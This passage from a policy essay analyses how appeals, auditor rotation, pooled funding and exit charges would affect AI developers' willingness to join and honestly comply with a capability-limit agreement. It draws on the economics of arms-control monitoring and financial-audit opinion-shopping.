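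Releasing the other five developers creates the same problem with each of them. The International Law Commission wants countermeasures to be reversible as far as possible for this reason, and the Vienna Convention forbids countries that suspend a treaty from obstructing its resumption. Training past the limit comes close to obstructing resumption, because a developer that already has a model at 0.66 has little reason to return to an agreement that sets the limit at 0.70.

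## Does the dispute process make developers more willing to join?

A developer that fears a false accusation can refuse to join the agreement in the first place. If membership is voluntary, each developer will compare what it gains from its rivals' restraint with what the agreement might cost it. A developer that intends to comply should join if

B > A + q × L,

where B is the yearly benefit it gets from the others' compliance, A is the yearly cost of giving the intermediary access, q is the chance of a false noncompliance verdict during the year, and L is the average loss from such a verdict.

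In an illustrative example, the benefit is 100, access costs 20, and the intermediary falsely accuses a compliant developer in 2% of quarters. The chance of at least one false accusation in a year is then 1 − 0.98⁴, or 7.8%. The developer loses 1,500 if a false verdict stands and 200, in time and legal fees, if an appeal reverses it. Without an appeal, membership has an expected cost of about 136, so the developer stays out. If appeals reverse 80% of false verdicts, the average loss per false verdict falls to 460 and the expected cost of membership to about 56, so the developer joins. In this example, the developer would join even if appeals reversed only 40% of false verdicts.

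Requiring a second independent test to agree with the first could do more. The yearly chance of a false verdict would fall to about 0.16%, and membership would cost about 42 without any appeal, even if the second tester's access doubled the access cost to 40. But an appeal can also correct a misreading of the agreement, which a second test can't.

Some developers would stay out even with the appeal. If a company's unusual software raised its false-positive rate to 5% a quarter, its expected cost would be about 105. A company with especially valuable secrets might put the cost of access at 70, which would bring its total to about 106. The company with the valuable secrets could well be the industry leader, whose membership the others want most.

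The benefit is also a reason to join only if a developer must join to get it. If the other five would hold back anyway, the sixth could stay out and benefit from their restraint without limiting itself. The members could prevent this by agreeing that no limit takes effect until all six have signed, but any one of them could then block the agreement, as a few countries have blocked the nuclear test-ban treaty.

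### Members who plan to cheat

An appeal that clears violators lowers the agreement's benefit to everyone else and makes the agreement more attractive to a developer that wants its rivals to hold back while it secretly goes ahead. The table compares two appeals that look the same to a compliant developer. It assumes that the intermediary detects 90% of violations and that a violator loses the same amounts from a verdict as an innocent developer would.

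| | Compliant developer's expected cost per year | Extra expected loss from cheating for one quarter |
|---|---|---|
| No appeal | 136 | 1,320 |
| Appeal reverses 80% of false verdicts and 10% of correct ones | 56 | 1,224 |
| Appeal reverses 80% of all verdicts | 56 | 405 |

Suppose a developer could gain 600 by training past the limit for one quarter while the others waited. An appeals process that usually upholds correct verdicts would deter it from cheating, but one that reverses 80% of all verdicts would not. Under the second process, if everyone else complies, a compliant member has a net gain of 44 a year from the agreement and a cheat has a net gain of about 239. The agreement would therefore be more attractive to developers that plan to cheat, which the other members would least want to join.

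Compliant members may eventually notice that others are cheating. If each of the five rivals contributes 20 to the benefit and three of them cheat, the benefit falls to 40, less than the expected cost of 56. An honest developer that suspected this would leave, and the remaining honest members would have even less reason to stay.

### When inspection reveals too much

Fair verdicts don't help if letting the intermediary in is too risky for a developer. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that a similar problem is the main obstacle to arms control. In their model, one state may secretly arm and another monitors it. The monitoring must reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the monitoring state would rather exploit what it learns than keep the deal.

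Monitoring is good enough to deter secret cheating when

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(W − V) − k.

Here δ is the weight on the next period's payoff, λ is the chance that a secret weapons programme succeeds within one period, and τ is the chance that monitors detect a programme that has not yet succeeded. S is the value the deal saves by avoiding an arms race or war. W is what the cheating state would get once armed, V is what it gets if caught, and k is the cost of the programme. The left side is the most the cheating state can expect to lose, and the right side is what it expects to gain. A programme likely to succeed quickly therefore requires closer monitoring.

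Closer monitoring can also expose unrelated secrets, which limits how much a state can safely reveal. If deterring cheating takes more openness than that, no deal is possible. In the model, if monitoring revealed nothing else of military value, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat.

Coe and Vaynman's main modern case is Iraq. It had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It still obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Those inspections could therefore never reassure other governments, which contributed to the 2003 war.

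Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which they could count through espionage, but not armies or air forces, which would have required inspections. Coe and Vaynman chose cases from different periods, involving different weapons, and the arms races in them account for about 40% of world military spending over two centuries. The cases rely on historians' evidence of what leaders feared, so they can't show how often the same fear stopped negotiations from starting.

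In the model, the monitoring state sometimes misses a violation but never sees one that did not happen. The failures the model explains would therefore occur even without false accusations, and an appeal could not prevent them. An appeal might even make them more likely, because new people have to see the evidence. In the example, the appeal gets a compliant developer to join only if the access cost is below about 64. If a panel, its experts and a second evaluator raised the access cost above that, the developer would stay out despite the better protection.

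The states in the model have to worry that inspectors are spies for the other side, which is less of a problem with a neutral intermediary. The intermediary can also choose checks that reveal less, since scoring a saved AI model in a sealed room exposes fewer secrets than reading its training logs.

### Replacing the auditor

Companies that already have an inspector may look for a more agreeable one. Financial auditing offers the best evidence because companies choose their own auditors and researchers can see what happens after a bad report. Chow and Rice (1982) found that, in a random sample of SEC-registered companies, companies changed auditors more often after a qualified opinion, a report that expresses reservations about the accounts. But they did not systematically move to auditors who issued fewer such opinions, and limited evidence suggested that they did not get cleaner opinions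 afterwards.

So companies seemed to punish auditors without gaining much. *Do companies successfully engage in opinion-shopping?* (Lennox, 2000) challenged that conclusion with British data. A company that dismisses its auditor is often in trouble, and its next auditor may well criticise it too. Whether the switch helped depends on how the new opinion compares with the one the old auditor would have given. If the old auditor would have criticised the accounts with 80% probability and the new one does so with 60%, the switch helped, even though most such companies still get a bad report.

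Lennox estimated these unobserved opinions using data on both companies that kept their auditors and those that changed them. The estimates strongly predicted which companies switched, suggesting that companies do choose auditors to avoid bad opinions and that they succeed. Garcia Osma, Gill-de-Albornoz Noguer and colleagues (2022), in *Opinion-shopping*, used the same method in Spain and found that companies avoided bad opinions by changing audit firms, but not by changing the partner in charge within a firm.

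*Opinion Shopping and Audit Committees* (Lennox, 2002) attributed 17% of US auditor dismissals from 1996 to 1998 to this motive. That is a minority, but American companies had to promptly disclose a change of auditor, along with any disagreements or modified opinions in the previous two years. The departing auditor also notified the SEC. British companies did not have to tell the London Stock Exchange that they had changed auditors.

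Audit committees, the part of a company's board that oversees its auditors, were less likely to approve these dismissals than other ones. But independent members were also more likely to leave a committee that disapproved; either they resigned in protest or managers removed them. The White House accord could face the same problem, because it relies on an independent board committee to act on an auditor's findings.

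A later study by Jong-Hag Choi and colleagues covered about 3,560 financially distressed American companies. According to the American Accounting Association's *Opinion-shopping for auditors pays off for troubled firms* (2019), 16% of the companies that shopped for opinions received going-concern warnings, compared with 28% of the others. Among companies that later filed for bankruptcy, 45% of the shoppers had received clean opinions, compared with 19% of the rest. Shopping fell sharply from 2004 to 2006, after Congress created a national audit regulator, then returned to its earlier level.

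The study estimated that 57% of the companies shopped, which is probably too high. It counted a company as a shopper if its decision to keep or replace its auditor statistically lowered its chance of a warning, so a company that kept its auditor out of habit could count by accident. The finding on misstatements is more telling, because only shoppers that switched auditors had more misstatements in their accounts than other companies. The researchers suggest that new auditors yield more easily because they need to keep a client long enough to recover the cost of learning its business.

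### Evaluators who need an invitation

An AI developer today can replace an evaluator or refuse to have one at all, because hardly anything obliges it to let one in. The White House accord has attracted six signatories, but that is weak evidence that developers would join an agreement with enforceable verdicts. The accord has no penalties, and *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that companies were already doing some of what it requires. Although the accord demands very little of its members, *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) reports that Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's Jeff Bezos attended the lunch where the other executives agreed to it, but their companies did not sign.

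The accord also lets each signatory choose an easy examination. Desai observes that an evaluator could agree to a narrow scope, leave out major risks and truthfully issue a favourable report. Customers might then mistake the report for a broader endorsement. A developer could get a clean report this way without dismissing an evaluator.

Evaluators face pressure over model access as well as money. METR's founder wrote in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes* that METR had not accepted payment from frontier developers for running evaluations. METR is funded by donations, but developers supply the model access it needs. Brundage and colleagues warn that evaluators who depend on future access may feel implicit pressure to avoid findings that could jeopardise it.

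The evaluators' own rules don't solve this. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, has published AEF-1, a set of minimum conditions for independent evaluations. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that these conditions cannot stop a developer from using future access to influence a current evaluation. They also don't cover recent employment, past consulting or pending job offers. In Bak-Coleman's invented example, during the evaluation a company offers its evaluator a job at four times the salary.

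Friendship could have a similar effect. *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (Krywko) quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies. Chiodo fears that evaluators who work alongside a company's staff and join them for Friday drinks will find it hard to criticise them. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) notes that METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges concludes that METR cannot be a meaningful check on Anthropic, which could withdraw METR's access at any time.

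Evaluators do sometimes risk criticizing developers in public. METR publicly disputed two of Anthropic's risk reports in 2026, and Apollo complained publicly about OpenAI while still negotiating its access. But we can't tell from these cases how often an evaluator chose milder words or dropped a point, and METR has acknowledged that its need for good relations affected some of its decisions.

An intermediary could make an agreement look successful by softening its findings. If it quietly dropped half of its noncompliance verdicts at random and there was no appeal, a compliant developer's expected cost would fall from 136 to about 79, so it would join. But the deterrent against cheating would fall by half. The number of members is therefore a poor measure of how well a dispute process works.

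Appeals may make an intermediary less tempted to soften its findings, because it can issue an uncertain verdict knowing that someone else will check it. Reversals also leave a record that members can study, unlike findings the intermediary never wrote down.

### Who chooses the intermediary, and who pays?

One response is to rotate intermediaries, giving each a fixed term that developers can't shorten or renew. Aier, Jones and Schroeder (2013) expect that mandatory rotation of audit firms would shift bargaining power from clients to auditors, who would no longer have to worry about losing a client over an unwelcome opinion. The fixed term matters because a new auditor that hopes to stay may be the most eager to please its client.

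Rotation loses expertise, however. If a new intermediary's false-positive rate were 3% a quarter instead of 2% while it learned the members' systems, a compliant developer's expected cost with the 80% appeal would rise from 56 to about 73. There are also few organisations to rotate among. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that the field of specialised AI safety evaluation employed only a few hundred people full time. Moving staff between companies would be easier and might prevent friendships from affecting the results, but the intermediary would still depend on the same developers for access.

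If all six developers pay into a common fund before the year begins, none of them can cut the intermediary's income by withholding a fee over a disputed verdict. Brundage and colleagues list other possible sources of funding, including insurers, a regulator's fund, and business customers in high-risk sectors. They don't recommend any of these yet because there is little evidence about which works best.

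A pooled fund can also have conflicts of interest. Six developers might all prefer a lenient intermediary, since any of them could be accused next. Philanthropic money may not be neutral either. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, argues that the industry has close financial and personal ties to many evaluators and the charities that fund them. The fund should therefore disclose its donors' stakes in AI companies, and no contributor should be able to set the intermediary's budget in response to a verdict.

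Good experimental evidence supports combining pooled payment with appointment by a third party. Esther Duflo and colleagues worked with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors. Those auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. In a two-year experiment published in 2013, the researchers assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had others repeat some of their measurements. In the second year, they also paid auditors for accuracy. The auditors became about 80% less likely to report a violation as compliance, and the factories reduced their pollution.

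The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the appointments alone. Gujarat's factories were also legally required to be audited, whereas a developer that joined voluntarily could leave if it disliked the appointed intermediary. The developer might also have more to lose by giving access if it couldn't control who sees its secrets. The agreement could let a developer object to an evaluator with a specific conflict of interest but leave the choice of a replacement to the appointing body.

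A charge for leaving would make it harder to escape a verdict by withdrawing, as North Korea tried to do in 1993. In the example with the appeal that distinguishes between false and correct verdicts, an innocent developer that stays to contest an accusation expects to lose 460, and a guilty one 1,370. If leaving during a case meant paying 1,000 but ended any further loss, the innocent developer would stay and the guilty one would leave, so leaving would be evidence of guilt. The charge should apply only while a case is pending, because developers would have more reason not to join if they could never leave without paying it.

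The law can also put a burden on developers that stay out. Without an appeal, the developer in the example falls about 36 short of joining, so a legal burden on non-members larger than that would bring it in. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI works somewhat like this. Signing is voluntary, but according to Brundage and colleagues, companies that sign and comply are presumed to meet the EU's AI Act. Signatories must accept independent external evaluations, at least when they can find qualified evaluators. Many developers had signed by January 2026, but Meta and the Chinese companies had not, so the incentive was not enough for everyone.

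A direct legal duty to admit an evaluator would be stronger, because a developer could no longer end an evaluation by refusing access, and one that planned to cheat could not avoid scrutiny by staying out. But developers also couldn't protect themselves by leaving if the intermediary kept getting the facts wrong, so a compulsory system would need a fair appeal even if it didn't need one to attract members.
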